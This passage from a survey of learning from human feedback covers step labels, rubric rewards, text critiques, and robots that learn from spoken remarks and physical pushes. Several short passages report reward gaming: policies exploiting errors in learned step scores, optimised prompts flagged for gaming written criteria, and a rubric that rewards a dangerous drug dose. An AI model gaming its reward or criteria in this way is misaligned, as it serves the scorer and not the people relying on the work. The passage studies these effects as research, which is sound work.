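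The researchers also collected ordinary comparisons for the main test, on answers to factual questions. Annotators took about six minutes per question whether they marked up one answer or compared four. The policy trained on the marked-up answers made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases, less complete in 9.5 per cent, and tied in the rest.

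Marks clearly reduced the errors that annotators had marked. But when annotators judged overall quality, they preferred the policy trained on marks for 61 of 200 questions and the other policy for 49, a difference that could easily be chance.

Part of this method still relies on comparisons. Missing information is hard to mark in a text, so the completeness model learns from pairs of answers in which one leaves out less than the other. It ordered 71 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the model trained on overall preferences. Comparisons seem easier to learn from when they concern one quality at a time.

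The separate rewards also conflict. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of its source material, and without the factual reward, it gave short, direct answers that were often made up. Changing the weights on the rewards changes the kind of answers the model gives, which helps fit it to different users. But someone has to choose those weights, whereas annotators who compare whole answers make that choice implicitly.

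### Labels on each step

One wrong step in a solution to a mathematical problem can invalidate the steps after it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and label each step as correct, wrong or neutral, up to the first mistake. The study used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or nowhere, so identifying which gives up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from judging only the final answer.

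The reward model learns to predict the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98 per cent each give a score of 0.82. If one of them falls to 20 per cent, the score drops to 0.17.

Lightman and colleagues used this reward model to pick one solution from many, not to train a policy. Its picks were correct for 78 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On recent exam questions that the model couldn't have seen, with 100 solutions to choose from, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 73 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for one trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61 per cent for taking the most common answer.

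The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models. They used their large reward model, instead of human annotators, to give both kinds of label to the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results with every amount of data they tested. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of label on school arithmetic problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's smaller number of step labels.

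The researchers also chose which solutions to label, much as robots choose which questions to ask. They mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In the tests with artificial labels, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Expert labels on every step are expensive. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that reward models trained on such labels typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard sets. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit errors in those scores, as it can with any learned reward.

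*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to train a model to find wrong steps in a solution without step labels. The model writes out its reasoning about the solution and then predicts whether the outcome is correct, and its reward depends only on this prediction. Checking the steps helps it predict correctly, so it also gets better at finding the wrong ones.

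### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned reward model. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives the policy a reward of 1 or 0. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe these verifiable rewards as especially effective in the two fields, and cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the examples. The policy has no reward model to exploit, but the tests may have gaps, and a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. People still have to supply the problems and decide what counts as solving them. Medical advice and stories usually have no single correct answer, so they still depend on human judgment or on a model that stands in for it.

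### Scoring a checklist

Gunjal and colleagues tried to bring some of the precision of checkable rewards to such tasks. For each question, a language model writes a checklist, or rubric, based on a reference answer. Another model, the judge, then decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a typical mistake have a weight of 0.9.

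One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The checklist has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the dangerous dose of 780 could still score 2.4, or 45 per cent, by meeting the criteria for using the formula, showing the working and taking account of the patient's data.

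A weighted sum can't express that one failure makes the rest irrelevant. This may be why it worked less well than a version in which the judge reads the whole checklist and then gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how models trained in various ways scored on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that grades answers with checklists written by physicians. The checklist rows use the overall rating.

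| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a checklist | 23.9% |
| Ratings by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklists a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklists by people | 34.8% |
| Checklists a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Checklists worked much better than plain ratings, but checklists without a reference answer were hardly better than ratings that used one. HealthBench also suits the method, since it grades with checklists and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. On a multiple-choice science test, which needs no judge, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

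Gunjal and colleagues didn't test checklists against a reward model trained on comparisons, so their study doesn't show that checklists are better than comparisons. They did use pairs of answers to test their judges. Each pair contained an answer approved by a medical practitioner and an altered version of it. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a checklist, and small judges improved most.

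According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and checklists for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone.

### Training on the words themselves

A checklist score is still a number, so it doesn't give the policy the reasons behind it. Critiques include reasons, and the obvious way to use them in reinforcement learning is to let the model answer, read a critique and try again, and to reward each attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this improves the second attempt but hardly improves the first, although users want a good answer the first time.

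Their first solution resembles that of Scheurer and colleagues, because it trains the model to produce the revised answer from the original question. But it also gives each revised answer a weight:

weight = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and two are correct. It then revises them using critiques, and all eight are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the first attempts average 0.25. Subtracting that average from each revised answer's reward gives a weight of 0.75, which makes the revised answers more likely. The usual practice is to subtract the revised answers' own average, which is 1. Every weight would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the successful revisions.

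The second solution trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, so every word of the critique serves as training data, even if the attempt failed completely. After training, the model can criticise and revise its own answers without an outside critic. Both methods beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Searching with comments

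Comments can also guide a search that doesn't change the model's weights. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model proposes a new version of some text, such as a program or the formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares it with the best version so far and explains the choice. The method keeps the better version, and the model reads all the comments collected so far before proposing another. The comparison is necessary because a new version can follow a comment and still be worse.

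For molecules, software estimated how well each candidate would bind to one of six proteins and how much it resembled a drug. The search reached an average score of 9.91 with comments and 8.17 with only the choice, which was about the same as the 8.13 from sampling molecules without feedback. When the researchers shuffled the comments between molecules, the score fell to 7.81, so the content of the comments mattered.

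But almost half the advantage over learning from the choice alone came from a single protein. The comments also contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known drugs, far more than a reason for preferring one molecule. The experiment shows that detailed information helps, but provides little evidence of what an ordinary person's explanation would add.

PrefPO, from Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), uses a similar loop to improve the prompts people give to a language model. One model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and comments on them, and another rewrites the losing prompt. The first model never sees the prompts, so it can't favor one because of what it says.

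On a set of difficult instructions, PrefPO's prompts succeeded 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for TextGrad, an earlier method that uses critiques without comparisons. But a separate model flagged 37 per cent of PrefPO's prompts for gaming the criteria, and 86 per cent of TextGrad's. Prompts can evidently game written criteria even when no reward model is involved.

### The price of a comment

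Writing a comment presumably takes longer than choosing between two summaries, but it's hard to say by how much. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 in 2023, but that covered the comparisons, ideal summaries and human evaluations as well as the comments. Marking up the text of one answer took no longer than comparing four answers.

The more serious difficulty is that a model has to interpret the comment. In the 2023 study, the selected revisions addressed the comment's main point only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for revisions by a model that hadn't seen the comment. Newer models probably follow comments better.

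The results also depended on who wrote the comments. In 2022, a model trained on 100 comments by Scheurer and colleagues did better than the model that wrote the drafts, but one trained on 100 comments from hired annotators did worse. The researchers suspect this is because their own comments often stated what the summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

Comments from different people are also hard to combine. If 60 of 100 people prefer the shorter answer, the Bradley–Terry formula turns their choices into a difference in score, though it loses other information. But if 60 comments ask for a shorter answer and 40 ask for more detail, a revision can satisfy one group or compromise on a length that nobody wanted. Marks are easier to combine. Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on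 whether a sentence contained one. With checklists, the disagreement arises earlier, when someone chooses the criteria.

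## 2022–2026: telling a robot in words what to change

A household robot usually has one owner, so it doesn't have to combine conflicting comments from many people. But it can't act on a comment as directly as a language model, which can read the comment and revise its text. A robot arm works with camera images and joint positions, so a program has to connect words like "move farther from the stove" to movements before they can change anything.

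Roboticists first looked for ways around this problem, either by giving users a fixed list of answers or by letting them push the arm.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison. A user watched two simulated cars, picked the one she preferred, and then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for her choice. With seven options, the second answer could add up to 2.8 bits to the one bit from the comparison.

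The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(feature f) = exp(β w_f d_f) / Σ exp(β w_i d_i)

Here d_f is how much the two trajectories differ in feature f, w_f is the weight of that feature, and β is higher for people who answer more reliably. Suppose two paths to the spoon differ by 4 in clearance and by 1 in speed, with weights of 0.5 and 1. The weighted differences are 2 and 1, so with β at 1 the user names clearance 73 per cent of the time.

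Ten students answered 20 questions of each type and then compared the two resulting cars in new traffic situations. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Each feature question required two answers instead of one, so a fair comparison would also have to count the time users spent answering.

In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more reliable when they were asked feature questions as well. According to the fitted values, when two cars' scores differ by 0.5, people pick the better one 94 per cent of the time with feature questions and 69 per cent without. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features. The method works only if the features have names that users understand, which rules out most features that a neural network learns for itself.

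### Pushing the arm

A person who sees a robot carrying her mug too high can push its arm down. Most robots in 2017 would give way, then return to their original path when she let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's reward function was wrong.

A push lasts only a moment, so the program first estimates the whole path the person wanted by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights with the rule Jain and colleagues used in 2013, using the bent path in place of a user-corrected trajectory. Unlike their robot, this one plans a new path immediately, so it can finish the current task correctly instead of improving only on the next attempt.

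Ten people with technical backgrounds pushed a seven-jointed robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried the cup too high or moved it over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got better results. Their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't find it any more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

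The robot had to consider only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. With more features, a push becomes ambiguous, because moving a cup away from a laptop may also bring it closer to the person, and the robot may learn from both changes. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) later developed ways to reduce this unintended learning.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

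Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can cover comparisons, pushes and sentences. The formula treats a person's feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed her the set. To learn from her choice, a program needs to know what else she could have chosen and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour the choice stands for |
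|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two trajectories shown | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | The demonstrated trajectory |
| Push | Any possible push | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving the robot alone | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Any instruction the robot knows | Any trajectory that obeys it |

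The probability that she chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, averaged if there are several, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. With two trajectories and β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The options a person rejected help explain what she meant. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and the formula accounts for this because "stand still" is also in the set of instructions she could have given. The method's weakness is that the program has to guess which options the person had. If it assumes that a user could have pushed the robot's arm in any direction when she could reach it from only one side, it will draw the wrong conclusion from her push.

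Because all feedback takes the same form, a program can also choose which kind to ask for next by calculating the information gain of each. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later, which supports the order that Palan and colleagues had chosen by hand.

Under the formula, some kinds of feedback are still more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends a result about demonstrations to corrections, and proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than either. But the proof assumes that someone has compared all possible trajectories. When a user has time for only 20 answers, how much each answer conveys matters more than what all possible comparisons would reveal.

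### Corrections that take effect at once

Several groups used sentences to change what a robot was doing. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) used a planner, a program that finds a path by minimising a cost. Their system translates a sentence into a change to that cost by adding a constraint or setting an intermediate goal. With one or two corrections, it reached success rates of 81 and 93 per cent on tasks where the original planner had failed.

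*No, to the Right* (2023), by Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, lets a person correct a robot arm in words, in real time, while sharing control of it. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), by Shi, Hu and colleagues, one policy gives commands in words and another carries them out. A person can step in with a better command, and the first policy later learns from these corrections. On three long tasks for a two-armed robot, this training raised the success rate by 20 per cent. Live corrections from a person did little better than the retrained policy, so the main remaining limit was the second policy's ability to carry out commands, which more corrections can't improve.

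These corrections mainly help with the current task. But a robot could also learn from "farther from the stove" what its owner wants in general, and then judge trajectories she has never commented on. Yang and colleagues tried this in the experiment with the spoon and the hot pan.

### A sentence as a direction

The method must represent movements and words in a common form. One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and another turns each sentence into a list of the same length. One can picture the trajectory's list as a point in space and the sentence's list as an arrow. The arrow for "move farther from the pan" should lead from any trajectory to a similar one that stays farther from the pan.

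The researchers trained the networks on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. "Move faster" fits any pair in which the second trajectory is faster, whether or not people prefer it. Because the sentences describe differences rather than preferences, the researchers could label pairs automatically by measuring speed, distance and success. They wrote short lists of sentences for each feature and had GPT-3.5 expand the lists to several hundred sentences.

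For trajectories A and B with points φ_A and φ_B, and a sentence with arrow ψ, the loss is

loss = −log σ( ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) )

The product in the brackets is large when the arrow points from A towards B. For example, in a simplified space with one number for clearance and one for speed, A might be (0.2, 0.5) and B (0.7, 0.5). If the arrow for "farther" is (1, 0), the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. If the arrow were (−1, 0), which is the wrong direction, the product would be −0.5 and the loss 0.97. In the real space, the individual numbers don't correspond so clearly to features like clearance and speed.

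The sentence network was T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers tested the space on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and pressing a button, using trajectories and sentences kept out of training. The arrow pointed the right way in 84.9 per cent of cases for the cube and 82.9 per cent for the button, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without further training of T5, the figures were 76.3 and 73.4 per cent. Even the better version gets the direction wrong for about one sentence in six, although some of these errors may involve trajectories that hardly differ.

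The simplest use of the space is to improve a trajectory step by step. After each remark, the program searches a fixed set of trajectories for the one that best matches the direction of the arrow. This improved trajectories in simulation but never reached the best one, because the program does not take earlier remarks into account. "Farther from the pan" may lead to a slower trajectory, and "faster" may then lead back to the first one.

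### From a remark to a reward

To avoid going in circles, Yang and colleagues used all of a user's remarks to train a reward model. The user watches one trajectory and types one remark. The program adds the remark's arrow to the trajectory's point:

φ_improved = φ_shown + ψ_remark

The result represents an imagined trajectory that the user would like better. No robot has performed this trajectory, and it may not be possible, but the reward model can still score it because the model's inputs are points in this space.

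The program then trains the reward model with two losses, both based on the Bradley–Terry formula. The first trains the model to score the improved trajectory higher than the one the user saw. The second compares the user's remark with others she could have made but didn't. If she asked for more distance from the pan, she probably cared more about that than about speed, so the model should also score a trajectory improved to be "farther from the pan" higher than one improved to be "faster". In simulation, training on both losses worked better than training on either alone.

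The loss for remarks the user didn't make applies Jeon and colleagues' idea, and it explains why a remark can convey more than a comparison. If a user is equally likely to make any of ten remarks, it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to specify which one she made. A comparison of two trajectories carries at most one bit, and she has to watch both to make it.

The real figure is lower. If she makes one of the ten remarks half the time, her choice carries only 2.6 bits on average. Different wordings of the same request also count as one option. The kitchen sentences concerned three features, each of which could go up or down, so they had six meanings and could carry at most 2.6 bits. Training also makes all the arrows about equally long, which leaves little room to distinguish "slightly farther" from "much farther".

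In simulation, the reward model learned faster from remarks than from comparisons on both tasks. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the simulated users tended to comment on whatever would improve the reward most, and the loss for remarks not made is based on the assumption that users do this.

### The test with ten users

Ten people then taught the real arm in the kitchen, answering 20 questions with each method. Half began with comparisons and half with remarks. After every five questions, the robot showed them the recorded trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest, and they rated it.

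Survey scores averaged 23.9 per cent higher for the language method. It also took 11.3 per cent less time per question, including typing. Ratings of the robot's best trajectory, taken over the whole session, were also significantly higher (p < 0.05). The table shows how many of the ten users found each method satisfactory in three respects.

| | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 | 1 |
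| Adaptable | 8 | 3 |
| Convenient | 6 | 8 |

Comparisons did better on convenience, the usual argument for them. Users who gave feedback in words watched half as many trajectories but saved less time than that would suggest, presumably because they had to think of a remark and type it. The time they needed also varied more than with comparisons.

The ratings for the language method dipped between the fifth and the tenth question, although the robot should have been improving. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early average may have been too high by chance, because there were so few users. Alternatively, people may be more lenient at first, and after five questions they had watched only five trajectories with the language method, compared with ten with the comparison method.

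A more serious limit is that the program picked the trajectories for both methods at random. Robots learn considerably faster when they choose comparisons by information gain. The study therefore shows that remarks work better than random comparisons, but not that they work better than well-chosen ones. Choosing which trajectory to show might also help the language method, but the researchers left this for later work. The instructions also told everyone to avoid the pan, so only the speed was left to personal preference.

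Finally, before the robot could learn from a user's first remark, the researchers had to record 321 trajectories in this kitchen and pair them with 496 sentences. Several users can share this data, but it covers only the objects in the recordings. For example, an owner who puts a glass of water next to the stove can't tell the robot to stay away from the glass.

### Letting a language model interpret the remark

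Later methods avoid this preparation by using a large language model that can already interpret sentences. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with pushes and other physical corrections. For example, a driver in a partly automated car might steer away from a traffic cone and into a puddle. From the steering alone, the car may infer that she likes puddles. If she also says "Stay away from the cones!", the language model identifies the features her remark concerns and estimates how much each feature's weight should change and how certain each estimate is.

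For each feature, the program then changes the weight by

(v ΔΦ + μ) / (λ v + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the driver's correction changed the feature, and μ is the language model's suggested change in weight. The number v is small when the language model's confidence is high, and λ is large for features not mentioned in the remark.

In the example, suppose the correction raises the distance from the cone by 1 and lowers the distance from the puddle by 1. With μ = 2, v = 0.1 and λ = 1, the cone's weight rises by 1.9, mostly because of the remark. With μ = 0, v = 10 and λ = 100, the puddle's weight falls by only 0.01. Without the remark, and with λ at 1 for both features, the cone's weight would have risen by 1 and the puddle's would have fallen by 1.

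In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, adding words to steering reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.08. For a simulated robot arm, adding words reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.044. This 56 per cent reduction is smaller than the "over 70%" that the abstract reports for the two settings together.

Words alone did about as well as the combination in these simulations, although the language model also received a description of what the correction had changed. But when fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a real steering wheel, the error was significantly lower with both kinds of feedback than with steering or words alone. They also ranked the combined method highest, but didn't find it significantly easier to use than steering alone.

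Abi Nader and colleagues' method didn't need paired trajectories and sentences, but it still needed a list of features. Their car had up to six, including distance to cones, puddles and other cars. None covered cyclists, so if a driver asked the car to keep away from them, the system would have no weight to change. It also took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to record and process a remark, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 40 to 80 metres in that time.

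*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses the problem of a fixed list of reward features. It uses a person's remarks to decide which features the reward should contain, and demonstrations to set their weights. This division seems sensible because people can easily name a new feature but have trouble saying exactly how much it matters.

### A reason for each choice

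Another successor, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), comes from Bıyık's group. It returns to comparisons and adds the reason for a choice. In its example, a robot should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box in every comparison is red and the small one blue, the choices fit a preference for red as well as one for large boxes, so the robot may later reach for a small red box. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, but the reason "because the box is larger" would.

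The method also represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers in a common space. It splits each trajectory's list into a part along the direction of the stated reason and a remainder. The reason part must account for the user's choice by itself, and the stricter version penalizes the remainder for giving the two trajectories different rewards.

The network has to learn from examples what "larger" looks like in an image. If the larger cube were always red, the network could learn a direction for "larger" that encoded colour and still fit every answer. The researchers therefore trained it on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red in some and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same, so only size could explain all the choices.

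After the colours were swapped, a reward model trained only on comparisons, using camera images and two training tasks, predicted the right choice for picking up a cube 17 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the model trained with reasons. With four tasks, the figures were 53 and 96 per cent. But when the input was positions instead of images, the stricter version did slightly worse than comparisons alone at pulling a cube, with 86 against 91 per cent.

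Users may not have to explain every choice. In the test with positions and two tasks, the stricter version's judgments on picking were right 82 per cent of the time when every comparison had a reason and 78 per cent when only a quarter did. But a program generated all the comparisons and reasons, the reasons were always reliable, and the main tests used 1,000 comparisons per task. The method therefore suits a company that trains a robot before selling it better than the person who buys one. Hwang and colleagues list using real robots, handling unreliable reasons and choosing when to ask for a reason as open problems.

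### Better questions and mistaken remarks

Robots can also use words to improve the questions they ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features a person's earlier teaching left unclear. It then asks for comparisons that concern those features and tells the person what to look for. In simulation, these directed questions beat a standard active querying method by up to 30.8 per cent when few questions were asked. In a user study, the directed questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

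This is a stronger baseline for language feedback than the random comparisons of 2024. The user still only has to make a choice, a convenience that Yang and colleagues' participants valued, and the explanation may keep her from overlooking the difference that matters. Testing typed remarks directly against such questions would show whether the extra information is worth the effort of typing.

Machines don't always learn more from words than from numbers. *FOSSIL* (2025) trained agents to follow instructions using either language feedback or numerical rewards. Language feedback worked about as well as rewards, but only if the agent also learned to predict the feedback it would receive. It did worse when objects were in places that had never appeared in training. The researchers suspect that their models hadn't learned to connect phrases about position with what they saw, the same difficulty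 a robot has with "farther from the stove".

Most of these systems also assume that the user is right. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) instead treats a correction about facts or procedures as a hypothesis. The robot accepts or rejects it based on what it has already observed, and checks if it can't tell. For example, it can open a drawer to see whether the spoon is there, as its owner says, but it has nothing comparable to check when she says that the arm moves too fast for her.
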